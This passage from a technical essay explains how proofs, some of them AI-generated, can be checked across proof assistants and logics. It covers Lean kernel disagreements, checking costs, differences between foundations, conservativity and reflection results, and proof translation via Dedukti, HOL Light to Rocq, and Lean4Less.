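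If the rules allow the step, the other kernel is rejecting a valid proof. Universe levels are an example. Lean assigns each type a numbered level to avoid the paradoxes that would follow if a type could contain itself. Propositions are at level 0, and ordinary types such as ℕ are at level 1. Functions from a type at level u to a type at level v form a type at level imax(u, v), which is 0 if v is 0 and otherwise the larger of u and v.

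A definition can leave u and v as variables, so the kernel must sometimes decide whether two expressions always give the same level. For instance, imax(u, imax(u, v)) always equals imax(u, v):

| | imax(u, v) | imax(u, imax(u, v)) |
|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v > 0 | larger of u and v | larger of u and v |

A kernel that checks the two cases separately will confirm this, but one that applies a fixed list of simplifications may fail to confirm it and reject a correct proof.

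Two of the Arena's corner cases, `imax-nested-absorption` and `imax-right-successor`, concern this operation. The official kernel and lean4lean reject both, while nanoda and con-leche accept both. con-leche's theorem guarantees that every file it accepts has a model, so neither file can contain a contradiction, and the official kernel is probably too strict. A checker can also be too lenient about levels. Two of the Arena's invalid proofs, `level-imax-leq` and `level-imax-normalization`, test for this, and all 36 checkers reject both.

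Rejecting a valid proof doesn't cause a false theorem to be accepted, but it can still cause a dispute. One of the seven valid proofs that lean4lean rejects is a 1.5-gigabyte test called `navier-stokes-euler`. If a checking standard required every kernel to accept a proof, a proposer with a valid proof could lose because of a weakness in lean4lean. The standard should state what happens when the written rules allow a proof but one kernel rejects it. The simplest remedy is to let the proposer rewrite the disputed step in a form that all the kernels accept.

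### The cost of rechecking

The Arena's full export of Mathlib is a 5.9-gigabyte text file with 112 million lines. The table gives the processor time each kernel needs to check it. The Arena calculates these times from the number of instructions, so they don't reflect the time a kernel can save by using several cores. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* also lists the memory each kernel used.

| Kernel | Processor time | Memory |
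|---|---|---|
| con-ron | 9.6 minutes | 4.2 GB |
| nanoda | 16.0 minutes | 5.9 GB |
| con-leche | 17.0 minutes | 4.9 GB |
| Official | 33.7 minutes | 9.9 GB |
| lean4lean | 40.3 minutes | 9.9 GB |

The fastest checker in the Arena, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds. Con-leche is also fast, despite being verified. De Moura reports that it checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads running in parallel.

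Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines of source code, but AI systems have produced much larger projects. De Moura cites Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with more than 13 million lines, and a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, with more than 50 million. He also mentions proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. If the work grew in proportion to the source code, con-leche's speed on eight threads would give these figures:

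| Project | Lines of source | Time | Export file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib (measured) | 2.5 million | 100 seconds | 5.9 GB |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 9 minutes | 31 GB |
| General Courtade–Kumar theorem | 50 million | 33 minutes | 118 GB |
| A proposed library | 1 billion | 11 hours | 2.4 TB |

The number of source lines is only a rough guide to checking time, because one short line can require a long calculation. Sutherland found that nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds to check the export of Alpöge's 17-million-line proof. The official kernel was still working on the same export three hours after nanoda finished, although it had already checked the compiled files module by module.

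Even 11 hours would be acceptable for a single check of an important theorem. The bigger obstacles are the size of the files and the need to recheck everything whenever the project changes. De Moura says the current method won't scale to projects of this size, and that external kernels need a compact binary format and a way to check only what has changed. A kernel that skips earlier results must rely on a record of what it has already checked, and that record becomes part of the trusted base.

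## When proposer and checker use different logics

Every kernel in the Lean Kernel Arena applies the same logic, but a proposer may work in a different one. Hales mentions an AI formalisation of much of a topology textbook, which Josef Urban released in January 2026. It was written in a proof assistant based on set theory, so a Lean kernel can't read it. Even with a translation tool, someone who trusts only Lean's logic would have to decide which theorems of set theory to accept.

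Mathematics has more than one foundation because of a paradox that Bertrand Russell found in 1901. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself exactly when it wasn't. Hales describes two repairs. Ernst Zermelo wrote axioms for set theory that rule out this set. Russell's type theory sorts objects into types, which makes the paradoxical expression a syntax error. The usual axioms of set theory, ZFC, descend from Zermelo's, and the logics of Lean, Rocq and Isabelle/HOL descend from Russell's.

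The proposer uses a logic T, and the checker uses a logic S. Whether the checker can accept a theorem of T depends on how the two logics differ and on the kind of statement proved.

### What can differ

*Excluded middle* is the principle that for every statement P, either P or "not P" holds. Classical logic includes it, but constructive logic leaves it out because a constructive proof of "A or B" has to establish one of the two, and a constructive proof that something exists has to provide an example. For instance, it follows immediately from excluded middle that every computer program either stops or runs forever. A constructive proof of this claim would give a method for solving the halting problem, and no such method exists.

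Lean's library derives excluded middle from the axiom of choice, so even a proof that needs only excluded middle has `Classical.choice` in its list of axioms. The theorem itself may not need every axiom on that list. For example, Artificial Wasteland's one-theorem file gained `Classical.choice` through a Lean update.

Logics also differ on a weaker principle, *unique choice*. Under this principle, if for every x in some set there is exactly one y with a certain property, you can form the function that sends each x to its y. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) compares how several systems treat it. In Martin-Löf type theory, a constructive foundation, a proof that y exists contains y, so the proof already gives the function. In homotopy type theory, unique choice is a theorem. In Lean and Rocq, you generally can't extract y from a proof that it exists, so you need an axiom to get the function.

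The logics can also differ on equality. In type theory, a proof of a = b is itself an object, so two proofs of a = b can be compared. In Lean they are always equal, by a basic typing rule that Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* calls *proof irrelevance*. Homotopy type theory treats a proof of a = b as a path from a to b, and two such paths need not be equal.

A *universe* is a type whose members are themselves types. Lean has infinitely many universes, one for each numbered level. Set theorists get a similar effect from inaccessible cardinals. nLab's *inaccessible cardinal* explains that the sets below such a cardinal form a model of set theory. ZFC can't prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible.

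| Logic | Excluded middle | Choice | Are two proofs of a = b equal? | Universes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Follows from choice | Standard axiom | Always | Endless ladder |
| HOL (Isabelle/HOL, HOL Light) | Yes | Yes | Proofs are not objects | None |
| Martin-Löf type theory | No | A form of it is provable | Depends on the version | Usually a ladder |
| Homotopy type theory | Optional | Optional | Not in general | Ladder |
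| ZFC | Yes | Yes | Proofs are not objects | Only with extra axioms |

These differences affect *consistency strength*, which ranks logics by whether one can prove another free of contradiction. But two logics of equal strength can be incompatible, and a weaker logic may prove statements that a stronger one refutes.

### A clash over a two-element type

In homotopy type theory, Vladimir Voevodsky's *univalence* principle turns a perfect, element-for-element matching between two types into a proof that the types are equal. Moving an element along that proof has the same effect as applying the matching to it.

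Lean's type `Bool` has two elements, `true` and `false`. It can be matched with itself in two ways, by leaving both elements in place or by swapping them. Univalence would therefore give two proofs of `Bool = Bool`, p from leaving them in place and q from swapping them. Moving `true` along p gives `true`, while moving it along q gives `false`.

If any two proofs of an equality are equal, then p and q are the same, and moving `true` along them must give the same result. So `true` equals `false`, which is a contradiction. The argument is short in Lean, where `cast p true` means "move `true` along p":

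```
theorem clash (p q : Bool = Bool)
    (hp : cast p true = true)
    (hq : cast q true = false) : False := by
  have h : true = false := hp.symm.trans hq
  cases h
```

The line that starts with `have` joins the two hypotheses, and the kernel accepts this step because it treats `p` and `q` as interchangeable. The theorem is harmless in ordinary Lean, where nobody can supply `hq`. Anyone who added univalence as an axiom could supply both hypotheses and prove anything. A proposer who works in homotopy type theory therefore can't settle a dispute with a Lean user by asking to add univalence to the list of allowed axioms.

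The conflict doesn't show that homotopy type theory is wrong. Its types can be interpreted as geometric spaces instead of as Lean's types, and a Lean user can study those spaces without accepting univalence for `Bool`. The *HoTTLean* project plans to bring theorems of homotopy type theory into Lean this way, though its model is not yet complete. The disagreement over equality matters much less for statements about whole numbers, because both sides agree on basic arithmetic.

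### Doing without excluded middle and choice

A stronger logic is *conservative* over a weaker one for a given kind of statement if every statement of that kind it proves can also be proved in the weaker logic. A checker who accepts only the weaker logic then has no reason to reject a theorem of that kind proved in the stronger one.

The logician Harvey Friedman proved the best-known result of this sort for excluded middle. It relates Peano arithmetic (PA), which has the standard axioms for the natural numbers and classical logic, to Heyting arithmetic (HA), which has the same axioms but constructive logic. If PA proves a statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where a program can decide R for any two given numbers, then HA proves it too. "For every number there is a larger prime" has this form.

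*When Agda met Vampire* (2026) gives the proof. For a fixed x, let φ be the claim that a suitable y exists, and let ⊥ stand for a contradiction.

```
1.  PA proves   φ
2.  HA proves   (φ → ⊥) → ⊥
3.  HA proves   (φ → φ) → φ
4.  HA proves   φ
```

Line 2 follows from line 1 by an older method, which makes a classical proof constructive by inserting double negations throughout. HA now proves that φ can't be false, but the proof doesn't yet provide a y.

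Friedman's trick turns line 2 into line 3. It replaces every basic formula B in the constructive proof, including ⊥, with "B or φ", and the proof remains valid. The formula ⊥ becomes "⊥ or φ", which is just φ. The formula φ becomes "there is a y such that R(x, y) or φ", which is also equivalent to φ. Since φ → φ is trivially true, φ follows, and the constructive proof contains a method for finding y.

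Vampire is an automatic prover that reasons classically, and Agda is a constructive proof assistant. *When Agda met Vampire* uses a similar trick to turn some of Vampire's proofs into ones that Agda accepts. It works for axioms of a restricted form, because the replacement must preserve the axioms as well as the theorem.

PA proves that every program stops or runs forever, but HA does not. Friedman's theorem doesn't cover this claim because a computer can't check the part after "every program". "Runs forever" means that the program is still going after every number of steps.

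ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, proves exactly the same statements of arithmetic as ZFC, however many times they alternate between "for all" and "there exists". In the 1930s, Gödel showed how to build a smaller universe of sets inside any universe that obeys ZF. He built it in stages, adding at each stage only sets that a formula can define from earlier ones. The definitions put all these sets in order, so one can always choose the first suitable set, and the axiom of choice holds in the smaller universe. Both universes have the same natural numbers, so if ZFC proves a statement about numbers, the statement is true in the smaller universe and therefore also in the original.

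The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the possible sizes of infinite sets, also holds in Gödel's smaller universe, so adding it as an assumption can't prove anything new about numbers either. Carneiro pointed out on the Lean community's forum that the hypothesis is independent of Lean's axioms, just as it is of ZFC's. If a proposer used it to prove a theorem about primes, the proof would fail a strict axiom check, even though a proof without it must exist.

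### Goodstein's theorem

Changing the strength of a logic can matter even for simple statements about whole numbers, and Goodstein's theorem is the standard example. Start with any positive whole number and write it in base 2, with the exponents in base 2 as well. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue.

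| Base | Starting from 3 | Starting from 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 26 |
| 4 | 3 | 41 |
| 5 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 1 | 83 |
| 7 | 0 | 109 |

The number 4 is 2², which becomes 3³ = 27, and subtracting 1 leaves 26. From there the sequence keeps growing for an extremely long time. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence still eventually reaches 0. For the sequence that starts from 4, the number of steps this takes has more than 121 million digits.

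His proof replaces the base with ω, the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity, and no sequence of them can decrease forever. The numbers 4 and 26 become ω^ω and 2ω² + 2ω + 2 (in informal notation). Raising the base doesn't change the ordinal, because ω replaces the base either way, but subtracting 1 always makes the ordinal smaller. Each step therefore lowers the ordinal, so the sequence has to stop.

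Set theory easily justifies this argument. PA can, in principle, verify the sequence from any particular starting number by running it to the end. But the general theorem implies that PA is consistent, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA can't prove the theorem.

Goodstein's theorem has the form "for every start there is a step at which the sequence reaches 0", and Friedman's theorem covers that form. The obstacle is therefore the strength of induction, not excluded middle. A constructive logic with a strong enough form of induction can prove Goodstein's theorem, but classical PA can't. If a proposer proves it in HOL and the other party accepts only PA, no rewriting will produce a proof that the other party accepts.

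### Where Lean stands

Lean's logic is very strong by the standards of ordinary mathematics. Carneiro's 2019 result, which he summarised on the Lean community's forum, is that Lean is *equiconsistent* with ZFC plus, for each natural number n, an axiom saying there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. This means that if either system is free of contradiction, so is the other. Each Lean proof mentions only finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many of these axioms.

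HOL is much weaker than ZFC. Starting from an infinite set, HOL can form the set of all its subsets, then the set of all subsets of that, and so on for any finite number of rounds. ZFC proves that some set contains everything these rounds produce, and that set can serve as a model of HOL.

| Logic | What it proves that the row above can't |
|---|---|
| PA | – |
| HOL | Goodstein's theorem, and that PA is consistent |
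| ZFC | That HOL is consistent |
| Lean with its three axioms | That ZFC is consistent |

People have carried out the step in the last row. SnO2WMaN (2025) announced in *FFL Monthly Report 2025/10* that a contributor called Palalansoukî had proved in Lean that ZFC is consistent.

Choice turns out not to be essential to that strength. Carneiro wrote in 2024 that Lean without its three axioms was probably as strong as Lean with them, but he had no proof. In September 2026, Carneiro proved a result in that direction. Excluded middle and two universes of types are enough for Lean to prove that ZF is consistent, in about 2,000 lines. The theorem reads:

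```
theorem PSet.con_ZF (em : forall p : Prop, p \/ Not p) : Con ZF
```

Lean reports no axioms for this theorem because excluded middle appears as a hypothesis named `em`. A constructivist who looked only at the list of axioms would miss it. Checking which logic a theorem uses therefore requires reading its statement as well.

Carneiro's 2019 soundness proof covered Lean 3, and Lean 4 added features such as nested inductive types. Carneiro says the proof therefore no longer applies directly, though later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes. con-leche's theorem, which assumes a comparable set theory, covers whatever con-leche's kernel accepts.

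### The transfer rule

Suppose the checker trusts S, and S proves that T is consistent. The checker can then accept certain theorems of T without accepting T's axioms. The theorem must have the form "for every n, R(n)", where a program can decide R for each n, and T must include basic arithmetic. The argument takes place inside S:

1. Suppose the theorem is false. Then there is a number m for which R(m) fails.
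2. A finite calculation shows that R(m) fails. T includes basic arithmetic, so it can reproduce the calculation and prove "not R(m)".
3. But T proves that R holds for every n, so T also proves R(m). T is therefore inconsistent.
4. S proves that T is consistent, so no such m exists, and R(n) holds for every n.

The argument doesn't use excluded middle, since a program can decide R. It needs only the proof in T, which S can check, and the consistency of T.

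Fermat's Last Theorem and Goldbach's conjecture have the required form, because a program can test any given case of either. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality that a program can test for each whole number. A Lean user can therefore accept a ZFC proof of any of the three without translating it step by step, provided that somebody has checked the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, both logics must also prove the equivalence.

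The rule works even when T contradicts S. New Foundations is an alternative set theory that W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. It has a set of all sets, and it refutes the axiom of choice, which Lean assumes. The project *New Foundations is consistent* used Lean to build a model of a related theory, and a known argument on paper then shows that New Foundations is consistent. The rule will apply once somebody formalises that last step too. A Lean user could then accept a New Foundations proof of Goldbach's conjecture and still believe that New Foundations is wrong about choice.

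### Why consistency is not always enough

Even if T is consistent, it can prove that something exists when it doesn't. Bresolin and Mamino give the example of adding to ZFC the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, so is the enlarged theory, because ZFC can't refute the new axiom. Yet the enlarged theory proves that some number encodes a ZFC proof of a contradiction, although no such number exists. For each specific number, the theory can also prove that the number doesn't encode such a proof. This doesn't lead to a contradiction because the theory never proves that any specific number does encode one.

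To accept an existence claim from T, S needs a *reflection principle*, a statement of the form "if T proves φ, then φ", for all φ of a certain kind. If S has this principle for claims that a number with some decidable property exists, it can also accept any theorem of the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where R is decidable. For each given x, T proves that such a y exists, and the principle lets S conclude that it does.

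| Example | Form | What S has to prove about T |
|---|---|---|
| Goldbach's conjecture | For all | T is consistent |
| There are infinitely many twin primes | For all, there exists | T's claims that a number with a decidable property exists are true |
| Some starting number never reaches 1 in the Collatz process | There exists, for all | T's claims of this more complex form are true |

S can prove such principles by building a model of T whose natural numbers match its own. *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?* (Rute and Olšák, 2025) works through this argument for Lean and set theory. Lean can build a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals whose natural numbers match Lean's. Any statement about numbers that this theory proves is true in the model, so it is also true of Lean's numbers. The reverse direction uses a model of Lean inside set theory.

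The numbers must match. Bresolin and Mamino point out that Lean can also build a model of ZFC in which "ZFC is inconsistent" holds. That model has extra, non-standard numbers, and within the model one of them encodes a proof of a contradiction from ZFC, though no actual proof exists.

Bresolin and Mamino proved in October 2026 that Lean and ZFC with inaccessible cardinals prove the same statements of *second-order arithmetic*, which can talk about all numbers and all sets of numbers. They have checked the direction from set theory to Lean in Lean. In their introduction, they imagine a mathematician who accepts these set-theoretic axioms and receives a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. Their theorem justifies believing the conjecture, whereas knowing only that Lean is consistent would not.

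Second-order arithmetic can describe most of the sets of real numbers that mathematicians use every day, including the graphs of continuous functions, but it can't express a claim about all functions from the real numbers to the real numbers. James Hanson argued in Rute and Olšák's discussion that the agreement extends well beyond arithmetic, but excludes theorems whose statements mention `Classical.choice`. Such a theorem refers to an object that Lean's axiom of choice provides without specifying which one, and set theory may have no corresponding object.

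The result bears on a complaint from Friedman, whom theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes as surprised, in October, that Lean doesn't export ZFC proofs. Friedman doesn't mind what format Lean uses internally, but says that after certifying a proof "it must export a primitive notation ZFC proof". He would allow the proof to assume inaccessible cardinals. For statements of second-order arithmetic, such a proof always exists, so what remains is to write an efficient translator.

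### Gödel and Löb

The transfer rule works only downwards. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931), a consistent logic can't prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. So a checker can't use the rule to justify trust in their own logic.

S also cannot prove the consistency of a stronger T, meaning one that proves S consistent. The statement "S is consistent" means that no number encodes an S-proof of a contradiction. A program can test each number, so the transfer rule covers this statement. If S could prove T consistent, it could therefore accept the statement from T and thereby prove its own consistency, which Gödel ruled out.

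Someone who accepts ZFC but doubts inaccessible cardinals therefore can't use the rule to justify Lean's theorems. Carneiro notes that the problem arises even in versions much weaker than full Lean, since ZF can't prove the consistency of the version with two universes, excluded middle and no choice.

One might hope that S could at least trust itself about a single statement P, by proving "if S proves P, then P" without first proving P. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this never happens. If S proves "if S proves P, then P", then S proves P. The proof uses Gödel's theorem:

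1. Suppose S proves "if S proves P, then P".
2. Add "not P" to S as a new axiom. The enlarged logic can now prove "S does not prove P", since otherwise P would follow.
3. If S does not prove P, then adding "not P" causes no contradiction. The enlarged logic has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged logic is inconsistent. So "not P" contradicts S, which means that S proves P.

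The checker can therefore only add a reflection principle for S from outside S. If an AI prover offered a proof, in its own logic, that everything this logic proves is true, either the proof would be wrong or the logic would be inconsistent.

### The fact that anyone can check

S can still establish that a stronger T proves P. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a finite sequence of statements, where each statement B is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A then B". A program can check such a sequence without determining whether the axioms are true. "T proves P" therefore means that a sequence of this kind exists for P, and the proposer's proof is one.

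Even a weak S can confirm claims like this. If a number with some decidable property exists, HA proves that one does, a fact that *The Σ₁ Provability Logic of HA* (2014) calls Σ₁-completeness. A constructivist can confirm that ZFC proves a theorem the same way they would confirm the result of a long multiplication. Metamath's checker already works like this, since it takes the axioms as part of its input.

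Lean users can also define another logic's formulas and rules as data and reason about what can be proved in it. *A formalization of forcing and the unprovability of the continuum hypothesis* (2019) did this for ZFC. The goal was to show that the continuum hypothesis has no ZFC proof, which is much harder than checking a given ZFC proof.

Confirming "T proves P" also lets S prove "if T is consistent, then P" when P has the form "for every n, R(n)". This holds however strong T is, because the first three steps of the transfer rule don't assume that T is consistent.

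This helps with an old argument over whether Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on inaccessible cardinals. Some people have suggested that it does, which Buzzard angrily denied on the Lean community's forum in 2025. But he added that his own formal proof would be in Lean's type theory, which is as strong as ZFC with such cardinals. Carneiro had thought about processing Lean proofs to show that they could do without these cardinals, but Buzzard said this is hard because universes are everywhere in the theory. In an earlier forum discussion, Carneiro considered replacing the inaccessible cardinals with smaller ones that ZFC proves to exist, but these don't support all of Lean's ways of building types.

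A sceptic about inaccessible cardinals can accept Fermat's Last Theorem from a Lean proof without waiting for that work. The theorem has the simple form, so the proof establishes in ordinary arithmetic that the theorem holds if Lean's logic is consistent. The sceptic doesn't have to believe that inaccessible cardinals exist, only that assuming them leads to no contradiction.

### A dispute about axioms

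The Laver function F shows what people can still dispute after they accept a proof. Richard Laver discovered it in 1992 while studying some of the strongest axioms in set theory. FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) defines it in five lines of code. The values F(0) to F(3) are 0, 1, 2 and 4, and F(4) is too large for any computer to store.

The claim that the program for F always stops has the form "for every input there is a step at which the program stops". *Non-dyadic Laver algebras* (2026) confirms that every known proof of it still needs I3, an axiom about a way of mapping an enormous level of the set-theoretic universe into itself. Qi (2025), in *Notes on Laver Tables*, showed that PA can't prove the claim, because F grows faster than any function whose program PA can prove always stops. Zhiyuan Zhang used AI agents to formalise Qi's proof in Lean, assuming I3. Lean's logic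 is stronger than PA and weaker than I3, but the gap between those two is vast, so nobody knows whether Lean can prove the claim without I3.

Suppose a proposer submits a proof from ZFC and I3. A Lean user can verify every step and accept "ZFC with I3 proves that F always stops". To conclude from this proof that F really does always stop, the user also has to trust I3. Kenneth Kunen proved in 1971 that a slightly stronger axiom contradicts the axiom of choice, which is some reason for caution. Even if I3 is consistent, that wouldn't be enough to establish the claim, because the claim isn't of the simple form.

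Whether a verified "T proves P" establishes P depends on one's view of mathematics. A constructivist accepts that T proves P, since checking this is a finite calculation, but may not accept P. If T is PA and P has the form "for all, there exists", Friedman's theorem provides a constructive proof of P and a way to compute the object that P says exists. If T is ZFC and P is Goldbach's conjecture, the constructivist can conclude that if ZFC is consistent, there is no counterexample, which is equivalent to the conjecture. For a statement like "every program stops or runs forever", the classical proof doesn't provide what a constructivist requires of "or", which is a way to tell which case holds.

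Predicativists object instead to definitions that refer to a collection containing the thing being defined, such as a set of numbers specified by reference to all sets of numbers. Lean, HOL and ZFC all allow such definitions. Most predicativists accept PA and classical reasoning about numbers. They can also develop some of the theory of real numbers without stronger assumptions about arithmetic, because ACA₀, a system for sets of numbers defined by arithmetic formulas, is conservative over PA (*Proof Theory*, 2017). They can accept Goodstein's theorem too, since it needs only a modest extension of PA's induction. But no argument they accept shows that ZFC is consistent, so a ZFC proof gives them a conditional theorem, and they cannot remove the condition.

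A classical mathematician who believes the axioms of ZFC will accept P as soon as a checker confirms that ZFC proves it. They may hesitate if the proof relies on Lean's inaccessible cardinals and P is complicated, and will probably hesitate if it relies on I3. Classical logic doesn't oblige anyone to believe a theory just because it is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, for example, then so is ZFC with the added axiom that ZFC is inconsistent.

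These philosophical differences matter little for Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. All three people can accept the theorem if they believe that nobody will ever derive a contradiction from Lean's axioms, even if they disagree about whether the axioms are true. For the twin prime conjecture, they need to believe more than that. A checking standard that names a logic should therefore also state which result counts as success: a proof of P in S, a verified proof of P in T, or a proof in S that P holds if T is consistent.

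## Translating proofs and certificates between systems

Someone who trusts only one proof system can still recheck a proof from another if somebody translates it. The trusted system's kernel checks every step of the translated proof, so they have to trust the translation program only to get the statement right, as with Lean's elaborator.

### Dedukti

Translating directly between ten proof assistants would take 90 translators, one for each ordered pair. With a common language, 20 are enough, because each system needs only one translator into the language and one out of it. Researchers at the French institute Inria develop one such language, Dedukti. *Deduction modulo theory* (2015) explains that changing Dedukti's rules changes the theory in which it checks proofs.

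Dedukti has almost no logic of its own. A file first declares a logic as a list of symbols and *rewrite rules*, and then gives proofs in that logic. A very small logic could look like this:

```
Prop : Type
Prf  : Prop → Type
imp  : Prop → Prop → Prop
Prf (imp a b)  ↪  (Prf a → Prf b)
```

The first line introduces propositions, and the second gives each proposition a type for its proofs. The third introduces "if a, then b". The last line is a rewrite rule, which lets Dedukti replace the left side with the right side wherever the left side occurs. The rule makes a proof of "if a, then b" a function that turns any proof of a into a proof of b.

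The function that returns whatever proof of `a` it receives is a proof of "if a, then a". Its type is `Prf a → Prf a`, which the rule makes the same type as `Prf (imp a a)`, so Dedukti accepts it.

Realistic logics need only a few rewrite rules. Dowek (2017), in *Analyzing Individual Proofs as the Basis of Interoperability between Proof Systems*, counts three for simple type theory, the basis of HOL, and four for the calculus of constructions, an ancestor of the logics of Rocq and Lean. A classical logic can add excluded middle as one more symbol, and anyone who rejects that principle can then look for proofs that don't use the symbol. *Dedukti* (2023) lists this kind of analysis as one of the project's purposes, along with combining lemmas from different systems.

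The declared rules become part of the trusted base. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (Blanqui and Vaishnav, 2026) mentions an early translator from Rocq that merged all universe levels into one. The resulting logic is inconsistent, so Dedukti's approval of a proof in it would not show that the theorem is true.

In 2018, François Thiré used Dedukti to share an arithmetic library from Matita, a relative of Rocq, with other systems. The library includes Fermat's little theorem. Thiré first expressed it in a simpler logic inside Dedukti, then exported it to Rocq, back to Matita, and to OpenTheory, an exchange format for HOL systems. *Logipedia* (2023) describes a larger plan of the same kind, an encyclopedia of formal proofs for several systems. Elementary arithmetic is easier to share this way because its proofs need few of the features that differ between the systems' logics.

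### From HOL Light to Rocq

*Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (Blanqui and Gontard, 2026) reports a much larger translation. One tool extracts HOL Light's proofs and writes them in Dedukti's language, and another turns the result into Rocq files. Rocq's logic is richer than HOL Light's, so the translation needs only three extra axioms. The choice of axioms still matters, because these three contradicted the logic of older versions of Rocq. Its developers changed that logic partly so that people could use the axioms safely.

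The main difficulty is size. HOL Light's kernel works in tiny steps, and even renaming a variable takes an explicit step.

| | Base library | Multivariate analysis library |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs as Rocq files | 1 GB | 91 GB |
| Time in HOL Light | 1 minute 10 seconds | 2.5 hours, including recording the proofs |
| Time in Rocq | 10 minutes | 21 hours |
| Time in Rocq with the Mathcomp library imported | 50 minutes | Several days |

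The analysis library has more than 20,000 theorems, each taking up roughly 4 megabytes. The package that Rocq users install therefore contains only the definitions and statements, and a separate script regenerates and checks the proofs. Users who don't run the script are trusting that someone else has used it to check the proofs.

### Whose real numbers?

A HOL Light theorem about real numbers, translated directly into Rocq, isn't yet a theorem about Rocq's own real numbers, because Rocq's standard library constructs them differently. HOL Light starts with functions f on the natural numbers for which f(n)/n approaches a limit. For example, if f(n) is n√2 rounded down to a whole number, then f(n)/n is 14/10, 141/100 and 1,414/1,000 for n = 10, 100 and 1,000, so f represents √2. HOL Light then groups functions with the same limit, and uses pairs of the resulting numbers to obtain negative ones.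 A translator that copies this construction gives Rocq a second type of real numbers, and Rocq's existing theorems about real numbers don't apply to it.

Blanqui and Gontard solved this by proving in Rocq that the two types are *isomorphic*, meaning that their elements match one to one in a way that respects addition, multiplication and order. They used a known theorem that any two ordered fields without gaps are isomorphic. A one-to-one matching alone would not be enough, because it could pair HOL Light's 1 with Rocq's 7, and then you couldn't use a theorem about sums in one system to conclude anything about sums in the other.

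The same method works for other definitions. HOL Light's proofs use a new type or function only through the equations that introduced it, so a translator can substitute Rocq's own version if someone proves that that version satisfies the equations. Blanqui and Gontard wrote about 8,000 lines of such proofs. Their automatic tactic handled 71 of the 72 recursive functions they tried it on, although some needed extra work by hand.

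Some mismatches remain after translation. HOL Light can't use a number as the dimension of a space, so it uses a type with that many members. The translated ratio test, which is a theorem about when an infinite sum of vectors converges, still uses a type for the dimension. If that type is infinite, the space in the theorem is one-dimensional.

The two libraries also measure vectors differently. HOL Light uses ordinary length, while Rocq's Mathcomp analysis library uses the largest coordinate. The ratio test requires each vector to be at most c times as long as the one before, for some c below 1. Take c = 0.9 and the step from (1, 1) to (1.2, 0):

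| | Size of (1, 1) | 0.9 times that size | Size of (1.2, 0) | Condition holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary length | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Largest coordinate | 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | No |

If a translator swapped one measure for the other, the theorem would apply to different sequences. Blanqui and Gontard therefore defined ordinary length in Rocq and used it in the translated statement. In a dispute, the safest course is to write the challenge in the checker's system, using that system's own definitions, and require the translated proof to establish that exact statement.

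### Rules that the target system lacks

Lean is harder to translate because its kernel treats some expressions as equal without recording why. Gaëtan Gilbert wrote an importer from Lean 3 to Rocq, then called Coq. According to *Alpha Announcement*, the importer needed a modified Coq with an extra rule about proofs of equality. Where Coq's restrictions on inductive types were stricter than Lean's, the importer switched off part of Coq's checking. A successful import therefore showed that a modified Coq accepted the proof, which is a weaker guarantee than acceptance by the standard kernel.

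The modified Coq eventually checked all 10,244 entries in Lean's standard library in under five minutes. It did much worse on the mathematical library, where the importer skipped 11,867 of 66,400 entries under a ten-second limit per entry, even though it wasn't checking whether expressions were equal. These figures are old, and Rocq now offers the importer as an ordinary plugin.

Vaishnav, in *Lean4Less*, instead removes two of the troublesome rules before the proof leaves Lean. The more important one is proof irrelevance. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are two proofs that 3 < 5, and the type C depends on which proof it receives. Lean treats the two proofs as equal, so it accepts the first definition below, although x has type `C h₁` and the declared result is `C h₂`. The second shows the same definition after translation:

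```
def implicit (x : C h₁) : C h₂ := x
def explicit (x : C h₁) : C h₂ :=
  cast (congrArg C (irrel h₁ h₂)) x
```

Here `irrel` is an axiom that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. `congrArg` uses it to show that `C h₁` and `C h₂` are equal types, and `cast` converts `x` from one type to the other. A system without proof irrelevance in its kernel can check every step of this version, as long as it includes the axiom.

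| | Lean's standard library | A Mathlib file on rational numbers, with its imports |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and theorems | 29,859 | 113,899 |
| Share that used the removed rules | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Size before and after | 226 MB, 261 MB | 1,485 MB, 1,501 MB |
| Time to translate | 18 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Checking time before and after | 2 min 19 s, 3 min 9 s | 5 min 11 s, 5 min 44 s |

Vaishnav rechecks every translated proof with a version of lean4lean that has both rules switched off. The tool also generates, for each entry, a theorem stating that the translated type equals the original, and Lean's normal kernel checks these theorems. The second test matters because a translator that turned every statement into "true" would pass the first.

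The added material is modest, but a single definition can take more than ten minutes to translate, and the tool runs out of memory on larger parts of Mathlib. The next stage, which translates this reduced Lean to Dedukti, is also a prototype. Blanqui and Vaishnav have translated test files and small libraries with it, but it doesn't yet cover Lean's fast arithmetic on large numbers. Their proof that the translation is sound assumes two basic properties of Lean's typing rules. They report that an earlier published proof of these properties is wrong, as its author acknowledges, and that a replacement is in progress.

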